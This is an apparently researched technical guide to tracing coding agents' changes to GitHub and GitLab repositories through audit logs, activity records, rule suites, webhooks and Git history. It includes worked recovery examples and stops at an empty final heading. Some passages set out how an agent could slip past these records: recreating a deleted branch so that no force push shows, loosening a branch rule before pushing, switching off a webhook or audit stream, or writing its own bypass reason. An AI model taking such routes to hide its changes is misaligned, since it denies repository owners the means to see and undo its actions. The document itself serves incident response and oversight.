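# GitHub and GitLab audit logs as a record of what coding agents change in repositories

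## How a hosted repository changes and where the traces are left

GitHub and GitLab are web platforms that host software projects and coordinate the people and programs working on them. Each keeps an audit log, which records who did what to an organization, group or repository, and when. Administrators use these logs for access reviews, external audits and incident response, which GitLab's *Audit events* lists as typical uses.

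A coding agent is an AI system that edits code and runs commands or API calls on its own to complete a task. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests through which one program operates another.) An agent with write access to a repository can add code, replace it or delete a whole branch, which is a separate line of work. With an administrator's access, it can also make a private project public or delete it. Anyone who later wants to know what the agent did, or to undo it, depends on the quite different traces that Git and the platform left at the time.

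### Commits, hashes and refs

GitHub and GitLab store projects in Git, a version control program. A Git repository holds a project's files and their history, which consists of commits. According to Git's guide to its data model, each commit contains a complete snapshot of the files, the identity of the commit before it (its parent), an author and a committer with a time for each, and a message. Git computes the commit's identifier, called the commit hash or SHA, from this content.

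Nobody can edit a Git commit in place. Amending one creates a new commit with a different hash. Each commit contains its parent's hash, so replacing an old commit means replacing every commit that follows it. Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025), in *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, call this a snowball effect, in which Git has to replace a million commits if that many build on the amended one.

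Hashes are hard to remember, so Git uses names called refs, such as branches and tags, that each point to one commit. A branch is little more than a file with a hash in it, and Git's chapter on references shows how to create one by writing a hash into a text file. A commit is reachable if following parents from a ref leads to it.

Suppose a repository's `main` branch points to commit A. An agent is working on a second branch, `fix`, which points to commit B, and B's parent is A.

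| Step | `main` points to | `fix` points to | Unreachable commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | none |
| Normal push of C | A | C | none |
| Force push of D | A | D | B, C |
| Deletion of `fix` | A | (no such branch) | B, C, D |

The agent first adds commit C on top of B and pushes, which uploads C and moves `fix` to it on the server. Git accepts the push because B is an ancestor of C. By default, a push can only move an existing branch forward like this, so everything reachable before the push stays reachable afterward.

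Next the agent squashes B and C into a single commit D, whose parent is A. C is not an ancestor of D, so Git rejects a plain push. The agent then uses a force push, a push that moves a branch to a commit that does not descend from its previous one. Now `fix` points to D, and B and C are unreachable, meaning that no ref leads to them. They stay in storage for a time but do not appear in any ordinary listing of the history. Git's manual for the push command warns that forcing "can cause the remote repository to lose commits".

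Finally, the agent deletes `fix`. This removes the ref but not the commits. A is still reachable through `main`, but D is not, because `fix` was the only ref that led to it. If someone had first merged `fix` into `main` with a merge commit, D would still be reachable. A branch's deletion alone is therefore not enough to tell whether any work was lost.

Git rejects a push that rewrites a branch's history unless the user forces it, but it allows pushes that delete or create a branch unless the server's configuration forbids them. An agent can therefore get the result of a force push by deleting the branch `fix` and then pushing commit D under the same name. An investigator who searches only for force pushes could miss this change.

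Some options can also affect more than the branch the user meant to change. The `--force` option applies to every ref in the push. The `--mirror` option makes the server's refs match the local copy's, deleting any that the local copy lacks. Many working copies have only one or two local branches, so a single mirror push can delete everyone else's branches.

### What Git does not keep

After the force push, the history of `fix` is A, then D. D lists A as its parent and has no field that refers to B or C, so the commits don't show that `fix` ever pointed anywhere else.

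Git records ref movements in a log called the reflog, but usually only in local copies of a repository. Each time a branch moves in a local copy, Git adds an entry with the hash and the time, and it does not share these entries with the server. Servers normally keep "bare" repositories, which have no working files, and Git creates no reflog in them unless an administrator switches it on. Hamano (2017), on the Git developers' mailing list, quotes a set of tests for this default. A platform may well switch it on for its own purposes, but a customer's clone would not include that reflog.

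The before-state is the value or commit that existed before a change, and anyone who wants to reverse the change needs it. For the rewritten `fix` it is commit C. Traces of C may survive in several places:

- The agent's working copy has a reflog, though perhaps not for long. Copilot, GitHub's own agent, works in an ephemeral environment, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*.
- A colleague who fetched `fix` before the force push has C in their own copy.
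- The push command prints the old and new hashes in the terminal of whoever ran it, unless they asked for quiet output.

None of these is a record that an administrator can count on finding.

To find rewritten histories, Rapaport and colleagues had to compare successive copies of repositories in Software Heritage, a public archive that revisits projects and preserves their earlier states. Of 111 million repositories, 1.22 million had lost at least one commit from a branch between visits. The real figure is probably higher, because the archive misses commits that were added and removed between two visits. Rewrites were most common on pull request branches, where contributors submit changes for review and often squash or reorder their commits first. Force pushes are routine on these branches, so a force push alone is weak evidence of damage.

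Tags are a more worrying case, because build systems often fetch code by tag name and their users expect a tag to stay put. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2026) counted 10.2 million tag moves and deletions in about 189,000 repositories. About 68 percent of the moves changed the files behind the tag. In March 2025 an attacker used a leaked access token from a maintainer's bot account to point almost every tag of tj-actions/changed-files at one malicious commit. Around 23,000 repositories used that build component, according to *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026). Once a tag has moved, the repository no longer records its previous target, and *Mutating the "Immutable"* recommends that platforms give users an audit log of tag changes.

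### Changes outside Git

A hosted repository also has data that the platform stores in its own database, outside Git. This data determines whether the project is public, who its members are, what each of them may do, and whether the repository exists. It also includes the rules for protected branches, which restrict pushes, force pushes or deletion. Cloning the repository does not copy any of this data, and commits do not record changes to it.

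This matters most when someone changes both kinds of data together. *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single privileged account can switch off a protection rule, push a change the rule would have blocked, and switch the rule back on. Git history then contains one ordinary-looking commit, and the two changes to the rule appear only in the platform's audit log, if anywhere.

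In June 2018, an attacker took over the Gentoo Linux project's GitHub organization, removed the legitimate developers, added dummy administrators and pushed commits containing commands to delete files. Git recorded the commits but not the membership changes. After GitHub's support staff froze the organization, the project force-pushed clean history over the malicious commits, which removed them from view too.

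The previous state of a setting is a value, such as private visibility for a repository or read-only access for an account. Git doesn't store these values, so the owner can't recover them from the commit history. Unless a log entry includes the previous value, the owner has to get it from somewhere else.

Yelgundhalli and colleagues built a tool, gittuf, that puts some of the missing records into the repository. It stores a signed entry for every movement of a ref and every change to its own access policy, so anyone with a copy of the repository can check them. In tests on the Git and Kubernetes repositories, it added less than 4 percent to storage. The platforms had not built it in as of June 2026, and most projects still rely on platform logs.

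### The routes an agent can take

An agent that connects through Git, over SSH or HTTPS, can upload commits and move refs but cannot change the platform's settings. An agent that uses the web API can do all three. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for Git references*, in the API version dated March 10, 2026, describes how a program can create, move or delete a branch without a push. Moving a branch to a commit that doesn't descend from its current one requires the `force` option, which is off by default.

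In that API, write access to the repository's contents is the single permission needed to create, move or delete a ref. A token that lets an agent add a commit through these requests therefore also lets it rewrite or delete a branch, unless a protection rule prevents it. The API's replies are also less informative than the output of a push. The API returns only the new hash after a move and nothing after a deletion, so the agent's own output will not contain the old hash unless the agent looked up the branch first.

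Command-line clients such as the GitHub CLI turn API requests into short commands, so an agent with a terminal and a token with enough permissions can change a setting about as easily as it edits a file. The remaining route is an agent that the platform hosts, such as Copilot. According to GitHub's guide to tracking Copilot's sessions, it works autonomously in the background after a user gives it a task. It pushes commits from GitHub's own infrastructure.

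### Four kinds of record and a test for them

However a repository is changed, a useful record includes what changed, when, which actor changed it, and the state before the change. The actor is the account to which the platform attributes the action, which may be a person's account even when an agent was using it. A record without the earlier state can still help to assign responsibility, but it isn't enough on its own to reverse the change.

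Git history is the set of commits reachable from refs. It is the best record of content, because each commit has the full files and a parent to compare them with. It is a much weaker record of who made a change, because the author's name is text that the committing machine supplies. In March 2021, someone pushed two commits to the PHP project's server under the names of Rasmus Lerdorf and Nikita Popov, neither of whom had written them.

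The audit log is better at recording accounts and settings. On GitHub, an entry, or audit event, can show the actor, the action, the repository, the time and, for actions outside the web interface, how the actor authenticated. GitHub's *What are audit logs?* lists these fields for the self-hosted edition. The list has no general field for the value before a change, so whether an entry includes that value depends on the event. Administrators of the self-hosted edition can also choose whether the log includes Git events, which are entries for a clone, fetch or push. According to GitLab's *Audit event types*, GitLab saves most audit events to its database and can stream all of them to the customer's own storage as they occur.

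The activity record is a repository's list of pushes and branch changes, separate from the audit log. On GitHub, it covers pushes, merges, force pushes, and the creation and deletion of branches, and links each to an authenticated user, according to GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository*. *openapi-github 0.1.0* on docs.rs, a code library generated from GitHub's API description, lists an entry's fields as the hashes before and after the change, the ref, the time and the actor. For the force push in the example, the entry would give C as the old commit and D as the new one, which satisfies all four parts of the test. GitLab's closest equivalent is its list of contribution events, which includes only limited commit details for bulk pushes.

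An agent session log covers one run of an agent on a task, and is the only one of the four that can show why a change happened. Copilot's log includes its reasoning and the tools it used, and GitLab's Duo agents produce separate AI audit events with the inputs, outputs and timeline of each session. Users can delete the logs of Copilot sessions that ran on their own machines, but can only archive the logs of its cloud sessions.

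Copilot's cloud agent also signs its commits and names the person who started the task as co-author. Since March 2026, each commit message has included a permanent link to the session log, as announced in GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). After a force push or branch deletion, an investigator may need to get the old hash from the activity record to find the commit and its link. Changes to settings don't produce commits, so they have no such link.

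## Force pushes and branch deletions on GitHub

To find the commits that a force push removed from a branch, an investigator needs the hash the branch pointed to before the push. The audit log's entry for an ordinary push doesn't include that hash. GitHub keeps it in other records, which differ in who can read them and how far back they go.

### The audit event for a push

GitHub logs a push as a Git event named `git.push`. In April 2026, GitHub's list of audit log events gave 25 fields for it, which include:

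- the time, the repository, and the organization and enterprise it belongs to
- the actor's name and account number
- an identifier and a hash for the access token, and the token's scopes (the permissions it carries)
- the user agent, which identifies the client program
- the transport protocol, such as SSH or HTTPS

A `git.push` entry has no field for a branch, a commit hash or a force flag. It has the same 25 fields as clone and fetch events, although cloning and fetching change nothing on the server. The entry therefore shows that an account pushed to a repository at a certain time with a certain token, but not what the push did. If an agent fixes a typo on one branch and a minute later force-pushes over a colleague's work on another, the two entries look alike.

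Git events are also harder to get than other entries because the log's web interface doesn't show them. GitHub's documentation for `git.push` lists the REST API, streaming, and JSON or CSV exports as ways to get them. But in a note above that, GitHub tells customers of Enterprise Cloud, its hosted enterprise plan, that they can use only the REST API and that GitHub keeps these events for seven days. An organization that plans to rely on streaming or exports should test them first. On Enterprise Server, the self-hosted edition, Git events don't appear in search results even if an administrator has turned them on.

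The token fields are the most useful part of the event, because an agent may push from a person's account with its own token. By August 2026, GitHub's *audit log events for your organization* also listed an `actor_is_agent` field for some events, and GitHub's *agentic audit log events* described an identifier that links an event to an agent session. These fields help identify the actor but don't contain a branch or a hash either.

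### Overrides and rejected updates

Two other audit events have the missing details. GitHub creates `protected_branch.policy_override` when an administrator overrides a protection requirement, and `protected_branch.rejected_ref_update` when it rejects a branch update. Besides the usual account and token fields, both have `branch`, `before`, `after`, `reasons` and `rule_suite_id`. GitHub doesn't define `before` and `after` in its list, but they are almost certainly commit hashes, since the rule suite identified by `rule_suite_id` has hashes under similar names.

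Suppose `main` accepts changes only through pull requests, and an agent pushes a commit directly to it with an administrator's token. GitHub logs an override event with the branch, the hashes before and after the push, and the reasons. If the token can't override the rule, GitHub rejects the push and logs the rejection. The `after` hash then belongs to a commit that never reached the branch, and `main` still points to `before`, but the event records what the agent tried to do.

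Both events also have a field for the fingerprint of a deploy key, which is an SSH key attached to a repository instead of a person's account. `git.push` has no such field. The event for adding a key, `public_key.create`, also has a fingerprint, so an investigator can match the two fingerprints to find which account added the key the agent used.

GitHub creates this fuller record mainly when a push overrides a branch rule. A force push to a branch without rules, which is routine for pull request branches, leaves only the `git.push` entry. If the branch's rule allows force pushes, there is no override either, so an agent that first loosens the rule and then pushes leaves an event for the changed setting instead.

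*GitHub Audit logs queries*, from Panther, a company that sells security monitoring, includes a query for investigating overrides. It finds every override in the past three weeks and collects what the same actor did in the same repository from five minutes before it to two minutes after. Panther uses this time window because the log doesn't explicitly show what happened during the bypass. That reason is weaker given GitHub's current field list, because the branch and the two hashes identify the push directly. The window can still reveal related actions, such as a change to a rule just before the push. But an agent can do a lot in seven minutes, and closeness in time is weak evidence that two actions are related. The query matches only event names that contain "override", so it misses rejected updates.

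### The activity record

For a force push on an unprotected branch, the activity record is the best place to start. Before GitHub introduced it in May 2023, users who wanted to see the pushes to a repository had to contact support, according to GitHub's announcement. Now anyone with read access can look them up on the website. GitHub's guide gives these steps:

1. On the repository's main page, click "Activity" to the right of the list of files.
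2. Choose a branch, or choose the activity for all branches.
3. Choose an activity type. The options are direct pushes, pull request merges, force pushes, branch creations and branch deletions.
4. If the list is long, narrow it to one user or a shorter period than "All time".
5. Open the menu beside an entry and click "Compare changes" to see what the activity changed.

Programs can get the same record from the API. They need read permission for the repository's contents, or no login at all if the repository is public. For example, this request returns the force pushes that an account named `mira` made in the past week:

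```
GET /repos/example-org/shop/activity?activity_type=force_push&actor=mira&time_period=week
```

GitHub's documentation for Enterprise Server 3.21 defines six activity types: `push`, `force_push`, `branch_creation`, `branch_deletion`, `pr_merge` and `merge_queue_merge`. A program can filter entries by type and by ref. The newest entries come first, with 30 to a page by default and 100 at most. The `before` and `after` parameters are for moving between pages, and a program can't use them to search for a commit hash. To find the push that removed a known commit, it has to go through the entries.

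Because `push` and `force_push` are separate types, a filter for pushes can miss force pushes. The `repo_pushes` function in Rundel's *R/repo_pushes.R* (2025), part of the ghclass package for R, always requests the type `push`, so its results should leave out force pushes.

GitHub's documentation is also inconsistent about the field names in the reply. The sample reply for Enterprise Server has `pushed_at`, `push_type` and `pusher`. The field list on docs.rs, which comes from GitHub's machine-readable description of the API, has `timestamp`, `activity_type` and `actor` instead, and *R/repo_pushes.R* reads those names too. Both versions have `before`, `after` and `ref`, so a script written for the wrong one would still find the hashes. But it could lose the account, the time and the type of change without anyone noticing, since ghclass fills in a blank when a field is missing. Checking a real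 reply before writing such a script would show which names to use.

GitHub doesn't state how long it keeps activity entries. The API's time filter covers at most a year, but it is optional, and ghclass omits it when a user asks for "all time". The website also has an "All time" option. These options suggest that entries can be more than a year old, but they don't guarantee that GitHub keeps them forever. Anyone who needs an old hash as evidence should save the entry.

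The activity record may not cover tags. The documentation on docs.rs gives the ref as `refs/heads/<branch name>`, which is Git's form for branches, and none of the six activity types is for creating or deleting a tag. After an attack like the one on tj-actions/changed-files, in which someone moved tags, an investigator may not find the old hashes in this record.

Activity entries have no fields for the token or the client program. The `git.push` audit event has both, but the two records share no identifier, so an investigator has to match them by account, repository and time. This is easy for an isolated push. If an agent pushes to ten branches within a few seconds, the documented fields don't show which audit event belongs to which branch. Matching is hardest when a person and an agent push from the same account at about the same time, because only the token would distinguish their pushes.

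### Rule suites

When GitHub checks a push against the rules for a branch or tag, it keeps the results in a rule suite. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for rule suites* for Enterprise Server 3.21, each suite includes the actor, the repository, the ref, the time of the push, the commit hashes before and after it, and an overall result of pass, fail or bypass. Requesting a suite by its identifier returns the result for each rule. GitHub's sample shows a push with the result "bypass" that failed a protection rule with the detail "Changes must be made through a pull request."

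The `rule_suite_id` in an override or rejection event identifies the matching rule suite, so an investigator can find how GitHub evaluated each rule without guessing the match from times and account names.

Rule suites also cover pushes that broke no rule. A suite with the result "pass" includes the same two hashes, so a branch with rules may also have a record of its ordinary pushes. In GitHub's samples, one push has an overall result of "pass" but an evaluation result of "fail". According to docs.rs, the overall result covers only rules with `active` enforcement, and GitHub also has an `evaluate` setting for rules. A team could perhaps use a rule with that setting to record hashes without blocking anyone. GitHub doesn't state whether it creates suites for branches without rules, but it probably doesn't, because there would be nothing to check.

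Access is more restricted than for the activity record, because listing the suites requires read permission for the repository's administration settings. The list can cover the past hour, day, week or month, and the default is a day. An investigator who checks on Monday without setting a period will miss a push from Friday. The list can't show pushes more than a month old.

Unlike the activity record, the list of rule suites can be filtered by tag, so it may provide old hashes for tags that have rules. The same requests work on GitHub.com, as GitHub's *rule suites* shows. GitHub also has an equivalent for a whole organization, which helps when an agent had access to many repositories and nobody knows which ones it changed.

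### The Events API

The Events API, which is separate from the activity record, provides the data for the activity streams on GitHub's website, including user and organization feeds. Its `PushEvent` covers tags as well as branches. The event includes the ref, the hash before the push (`before`) and the hash after it (`head`), according to GitHub's description of event types.

A `PushEvent` has no force flag, but an investigator who has both commits can tell whether the push was forced by checking if `before` is an ancestor of `head`.

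`DeleteEvent` is less useful because it has no hash. It has the name of the branch or tag and shows whether a user or a deploy key deleted it. An investigator has to look for the latest `PushEvent` on the same ref, whose `head` should be the commit the branch pointed to when it was deleted. `CreateEvent` has no hash either, so if an agent creates a branch and deletes it without pushing to it, the feed may contain no hash for that branch.

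The feed is also limited to 300 events from the past 30 days, and new events can take between 30 seconds and six hours to appear, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for events*. Comments, reviews, changes to issues and users starring the repository all count toward the 300, so a push to a popular project can drop out of the feed long before the 30 days are over. An agent that comments on many issues would make this happen sooner.

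Anyone can read a public repository's feed without logging in, so an outside researcher could collect it continuously and keep old hashes that the project's team never saved. Someone who starts investigating a week after the event is more likely to find the answer in the activity record.

### The push webhook

A webhook is a message that GitHub sends to a server the customer chooses when a certain event occurs. The push webhook describes a ref change most completely. GitHub's *Webhook events and payloads* lists its contents as including the full ref, the hashes before and after the change, and three flags, `created`, `deleted` and `forced`. GitHub sends it for changes to branches and tags, including deletions.

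The message has two fields that seem to identify the person responsible. `pusher` contains Git author or committer information, which is easy to forge. `sender` is better evidence because it is a GitHub account, but GitHub sometimes can't connect an event to a user and enters a placeholder account named `ghost` instead. GitHub advises against relying on `sender` to identify who caused an event. The message has no field for the token.

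Several limits apply to large pushes:

- If someone pushes more than 5,000 branches at once, GitHub creates no events.
- If someone pushes more than three tags at once, GitHub creates no events for the tags.
- If a message would exceed 25 MB, GitHub doesn't deliver it.
- The list of commits in a message stops at 2,048.

The limit on tags is the most serious. A security team would want to know if an agent or an attacker redirected all of a project's tags in a single push, but the webhook would send nothing about it.

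GitHub's separate `delete` webhook doesn't include a commit hash, and GitHub doesn't send it when someone deletes more than three tags at once. A team that wants to restore deleted branches should subscribe to the `push` webhook, which covers deletions and includes the hash of the branch's last commit.

A webhook sends events as they happen, so it can provide a record of a change only if someone set it up beforehand and the customer stores the messages. The stored copy stays available regardless of how long GitHub keeps its own records. If the webhook has a secret, GitHub signs each message with it, so the receiving server can check that the message came from GitHub. An agent with administrator access could switch the webhook off before making a change, but GitHub's audit log has events for deactivating and deleting webhooks.

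### Deleting a branch without a push

An agent can delete a branch through the API, or through the website if it controls a browser. GitHub's descriptions of Git events and protected-branch events don't make clear whether either method produces an audit event. GitHub defines `git.push` as "Changes were pushed to a repository", and the transport protocol field fits a Git connection better than a click on a web page. It is also unclear whether an audit event is produced when an agent moves a branch with the API's `force` option.

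An administrator can find out by deleting a test branch each way and checking the log for new events. A `git.push` entry alone would be of limited use, because that event has no field for the branch or its deletion.

The other records are more promising because GitHub defines their deletion entries by the outcome. GitHub sends the `delete` webhook when "a Git branch or tag is deleted", however that happens, and defines `DeleteEvent` in almost the same words. The activity record for a deletion has the type `branch_deletion` and should have the hash of the branch's last commit in `before`. That hash is especially useful after a deletion through the API, because the API's response doesn't include it.

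### A force push on an unprotected branch

Suppose an agent works in a repository named `shop`, using a token from a developer's account, `mira`. The commits are those of the earlier example: `main` points to A, and `fix` points to C, with B between them. No rule applies to `fix`. At 14:05 the agent squashes B and C into D and force-pushes it. The next morning Mira notices that some tests are missing. Going by the documented fields, she should find the following:

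| Record | What it contains for this push | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| `git.push` audit event | Repository, account, token, time, protocol | Branch, C, D, force flag |
| Override or rejection event | No entry, because no rule applied | Everything |
| Activity record | Type `force_push`, branch `fix`, before C, after D, account, time | Token |
| Rule suite | Probably no entry | Everything |
| Events API | `PushEvent` on `fix`, before C, head D, account, time | Force flag, token |
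| Push webhook, if already set up | Branch `fix`, before C, after D, `forced` set to true, sender | Token |

Mira opens the activity view, selects the branch `fix` and finds the force push, whose entry includes the hash of C. From C she can trace the parents back to B and then to A, which is still reachable from `main`. The lost commits are the ones reachable from C but not from any current ref, which here are B and C. In a copy of the repository that contains both C and D, `git log D..C` lists them, with the real hashes in place of the letters.

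A new clone won't include C, because cloning copies only objects reachable from refs. Mira needs a copy made before the push, such as a colleague's, or she can get C from GitHub by its hash while GitHub still stores it.

If she has the webhook's message, she can't identify the removed commits from its list of commits. The list includes only the commits that the push added, so it contains D but not B or C. Its length doesn't indicate how many commits were removed either, because a force push that adds one commit can remove fifty.

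Losing commits doesn't always mean losing work, so Mira should compare the files in C with those in D. If they are identical, the agent just combined two commits into one, and only the intermediate history is missing. If C contains the tests and D doesn't, the agent dropped them when it squashed the commits, and she can copy them back from C.

To find out whether the push came from the agent or from someone else using her account, Mira asks an administrator for the `git.push` events around 14:05. If there is only one for `shop`, its token identifier shows the credential used for the push. The administrator has to look within seven days, because after that GitHub's audit log will no longer show the token, though the activity entry may still show the account.

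The agent may have force-pushed `fix` several times that day. If so, Mira has to check the `before` hash of every force push, because each one may lead to different lost commits. Each `before` hash in the branch's entries should also match the `after` hash of the previous entry. If they don't match, the list is missing a change.

She should also select the branch before she selects an activity type. If the agent had deleted `fix` and then pushed D under the same name, the branch's entries would show a deletion with C as the old hash and then a creation with D as the new one, instead of a force push. The Events API doesn't give a hash for either step, so to find C there she would need the `PushEvent` from the earlier push of C, if it is still among the latest 300 events.

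## Force pushes and branch deletions on GitLab

If Mira kept `shop` on GitLab instead, the audit log would help her even less, because GitLab doesn't save its audit event for pushes. She would have to start with the project's activity events. These contain the old and new hashes but don't mark force pushes, so she would have to work out from the commits whether a push was forced.

### Saved and streamed audit events

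GitLab customers on the Premium and Ultimate plans can look up audit events saved in GitLab's database, using a dashboard or an API. Some events are available only through streaming, which requires Ultimate.

GitLab's event for Git traffic, `repository_git_operation`, covers pushes, pulls and clones by signed-in users over SSH or HTTPS, as well as downloads from the website. GitLab marks it as not saved in its table of event types, which runs to version 19.2, so it is available only through a stream. If nobody had set up a stream before the agent's push, the event can't be looked up afterwards, and a stream set up later won't include it.

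The saved log does include some related changes:

- `merge_request_merged`, since version 17.5, for merging a merge request, which is GitLab's equivalent of a pull request
- `project_blobs_removal` and `project_text_replacement`, for removing file contents or replacing text in a repository through the project's settings or the GraphQL API
- `manually_trigger_housekeeping`, for starting the server's maintenance of a repository by hand

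The saved log can therefore show that an agent merged `fix` into `main`, but not that it pushed straight to `main`.

An audit event stream can also omit pushes. Customers can filter it by event type, and a filter that leaves out `repository_git_operation` excludes every push. An agent with enough access could also delete the stream's destination before pushing, but GitLab saves an event for that deletion.

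### The streamed event for a push

According to GitLab's *Audit event schema and examples*, every streamed event has the same outer fields. They include the author's name and number, the project's path, the IP address, the time and the event type. A `details` object holds the rest and has no fixed schema. For a push by Mira over SSH, the event would look roughly like this, adapted from GitLab's example of a fetch and shortened:

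```json
{
  "event_type": "repository_git_operation",
  "created_at": "2026-12-03T14:05:10.201Z",
  "author_id": 52,
  "author_name": "Mira",
  "entity_path": "example-group/shop",
  "ip_address": "203.0.113.8",
  "details": {
    "custom_message": {
      "action": "git-receive-pack",
      "protocol": "ssh",
      "received_bytes": 1890,
      "written_bytes": 310,
      "gl_key_type": "key",
      "gl_key_id": 71
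    }
  }
}
```

The `action` field is `git-receive-pack` for a push and `git-upload-pack` for a fetch or clone, after the Git programs that handle them on the server. GitLab documents no field for a branch, a commit hash or a force flag.

GitLab's feature request *Differentiate between regular push and force push for audit event streaming* also found that the payloads of an ordinary push and a force push were identical except for the event's identifier and time. In another request, *Mark types of push*, an administrator asked for a quick way to tell whether someone had force-pushed after a rebase, or had deleted a branch and recreated it.

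The developer who proposed the event in GitLab's *Add git audit streaming events* wanted to find out who had downloaded a repository, especially before leaving a job. This helps explain why it records the account, the address and the number of bytes, which are useful for that purpose but reveal little about a push. Deleting a branch uploads no commits, so `received_bytes` should be small, but it would also be small for a one-line fix.

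The event also records less than GitHub's `git.push` about the credential used for a push. It identifies an SSH key or certificate, but GitLab lists no field for an access token. If an agent pushes over HTTPS with Mira's token, the event records her name, and the IP address may be the only sign that she didn't make the push herself.

GitLab doesn't capture Git operations by users who are not signed in, such as downloads of a public project, so the stream doesn't include everyone who copied the code. This hardly affects an investigation of changes, since pushing requires an account or key.

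### Saved events for policy bypasses

GitLab saves an audit event when an account bypasses a merge request approval policy to push to a branch or delete it. These policies are an Ultimate feature that lets a security team set rules for many projects at once. According to GitLab's *Merge request approval policies*, the `prevent_pushing_and_force_pushing` setting blocks pushes to the protected branches that the policy covers, and `block_branch_modification` stops users from deleting those branches or removing their protection.

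A policy can also list exceptions under `bypass_settings`. They can be people, access tokens or service accounts, which are accounts for programs. GitLab saves all of the following events:

| Event | What happened | Since version |
|---|---|---|
| `security_policy_service_account_push_bypass` | A service account pushed despite the policy | 18.2 |
| `security_policy_access_token_push_bypass` | Someone pushed with an exempt token | 18.2 |
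| `security_policy_user_push_bypass` | An exempt user pushed | 18.4 |
| `security_policy_service_account_branch_deletion_bypass` | A service account deleted a protected branch | 18.9 |
| `security_policy_access_token_branch_deletion_bypass` | Someone deleted a protected branch with an exempt token | 18.9 |
| `security_policy_protected_branch_bypass` | A push bypassed the branch's own push restriction, which the policy overrode | 18.10 |

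GitLab added the deletion events in response to a customer's request. GitLab's *Service Account Exceptions for MRAPs* describes an organization that wanted its automation, but not its developers, to be able to delete protected branches such as `integration` and `develop`. At the time, an exempt service account could push to a protected branch but not delete it. The resulting change, *Allow deletion of non-main protected branches with bypass_settings*, extended the exception to deleting protected branches other than the main one.

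GitLab logs these events in the security policy project, a separate project that holds the policies, so an investigator who checks only the audit events of `shop` may find nothing. In the original design, *Exceptions and bypass in MR approval policies* (sashi_kumar, 2025), the entry for a push would identify the branch and the service account or token. The entry for the 18.10 event also includes the project, the policy's name and a reason, according to GitLab's *Allow MRAP bypass_settings to override protected branch restrictions*. Neither description mentions commit hashes, so the investigator still needs another record to find the lost commits.

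The reason comes from whoever pushes. An exempt user has to supply it as an option of the push command:

```
git push -o security_policy.bypass_reason="Restore release build" origin HEAD:main
```

An agent working from that user's account can write the reason itself. The text may help explain what the agent was trying to do, but it isn't evidence that a person approved the push.

Many force pushes and deletions produce no bypass event because there was no blocking policy to bypass. Policies apply only to protected branches, not to ordinary working branches like `fix`. A policy in warn mode, which lets teams try out rules before enforcing them, doesn't block pushes either.

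The push setting also doesn't apply to creating a branch, which the ordinary protection rules control. If those rules allow it, an agent with a deletion exception could delete `develop` and push a different history under the same name. The log would then contain a deletion bypass but perhaps no push bypass.

The event name `protected_branch_removed` most likely means that someone removed a branch's protection, not the branch itself. The three actions in GitLab's *Protected branches log audits events*, the change that introduced such events, were protecting a branch, unprotecting it and changing its permissions.

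### The project's activity events

GitLab lists each project's activity events on every plan, including Free. Pushes appear in the "Push events" tab under Manage > Activity. GitLab removes these events after three years, according to its *Manage projects*.

Programs can get the same list from the API. This request returns push events in `shop` from the start of December:

```
GET /projects/example-group%2Fshop/events?action=pushed&after=2026-11-30&before=2026-12-05
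```

GitLab's *Events API* describes the result as a project's visible events, so what a program receives probably depends on its account's access to the project. It can filter them by date and by type of action but not by branch, so Mira has to pick out the entries for `fix` herself. The part of the force push's entry that matters would be:

```json
"push_data": {
  "action": "pushed",
  "ref_type": "branch",
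  "ref": "fix",
  "commit_from": "C",
  "commit_to": "D"
}
```

The real entry has full hashes instead of letters, and it also includes the author, the number of commits and a commit's title. GitLab's API guide doesn't define `commit_from`. In Debian's copy of the GitLab 17.6.5 test file *push_event_payload_service_spec.rb*, `commit_from` is the hash that the ref pointed to before the push, and `commit_to` is the hash it pointed to afterward.

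The same tests define three actions, `created`, `removed` and `pushed`. A force push counts as `pushed`. When someone deletes a branch, `commit_to` is empty and `commit_from` keeps the branch's last commit, which GitHub's `DeleteEvent` doesn't contain. In *Display last commit of deleted branch in push events*, GitLab developer Coutable argued that an accidentally deleted branch is easier to restore if the page shows the hash of its last commit.

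The hash recorded for a branch deletion may sometimes be wrong. GitLab's *Incorrect commit shown in event history when a branch was deleted* describes a case in which someone pushed another commit to a feature branch after opening a merge request. The merge went ahead and the source branch disappeared, but the trunk never received the changes. The investigator listed all of the project's push events with their refs, authors and hashes, and reported that the history showed the wrong commit for the deletion. Mira should therefore compare a deletion's `commit_from` with the `commit_to` of the branch's previous push and, if they differ, keep both hashes until she has looked at the commits.

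That investigator filtered for events with the action `pushed` and then printed a second, more specific action for each. So the filter in the request above probably returns creations and deletions too. If a known deletion doesn't appear, Mira can repeat the request without the filter.

The events also cover tags, with `tag` as the `ref_type`. A tag event with the action `pushed` should mean that someone moved an existing tag, since a new tag would have the action `created`. Any such move is worth reviewing, whether the tag moved forward or back in the history.

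### Testing for a force push

Mira can identify a force push by testing whether the old commit is an ancestor of the new one, in a copy of the repository that contains both:

```
git merge-base --is-ancestor C D
echo $?
```

The second line prints the result of the first. A 0 means that C is an ancestor of D, and a 1 means that it isn't. Any other number means that the test failed, usually because the copy lacks one of the commits. In the example from the first section, the events for `fix` would lead to these conclusions:

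| `commit_from` | `commit_to` | Test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | B | Not needed | Someone created the branch |
| B | C | 0 | Ordinary push, with nothing lost |
| C | D | 1 | Force push, which removed B and C from the branch |
| D | none | Not needed | Someone deleted the branch |

The test shows the effect of a push, not the command used. If an agent uses `--force` on a push that would have been a fast-forward anyway, the test returns 0 and the branch loses no commits.

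The old commit is often no longer available. In GitLab's *Unreachable commit notified by webhook cannot be retrieved*, a user reported that GitLab sent the hash of a replaced commit but the commit couldn't be fetched, apparently because the server had already cleaned it up. Mira can't recover the work from GitLab in that case, but she can still identify the force push. A full clone that contains D also contains every ancestor of D, so if C is missing, it isn't an ancestor of D and the push must have been a force push. This doesn't work with a shallow clone, which leaves out older history.

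D may also be missing if the agent force-pushed again later. Suppose `fix` now points to a commit E, and a full clone of the branch has neither C nor D. Mira then knows that at least one push after C rewrote the branch, because C would otherwise be among E's ancestors. She can't tell which push rewrote it without a copy of D.

If the agent deleted `fix` and then pushed D under the same name, the deletion event has only `commit_from` and the creation event has only `commit_to`, so Mira has to take one hash from each event and test those two.

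### Pushes that change many branches

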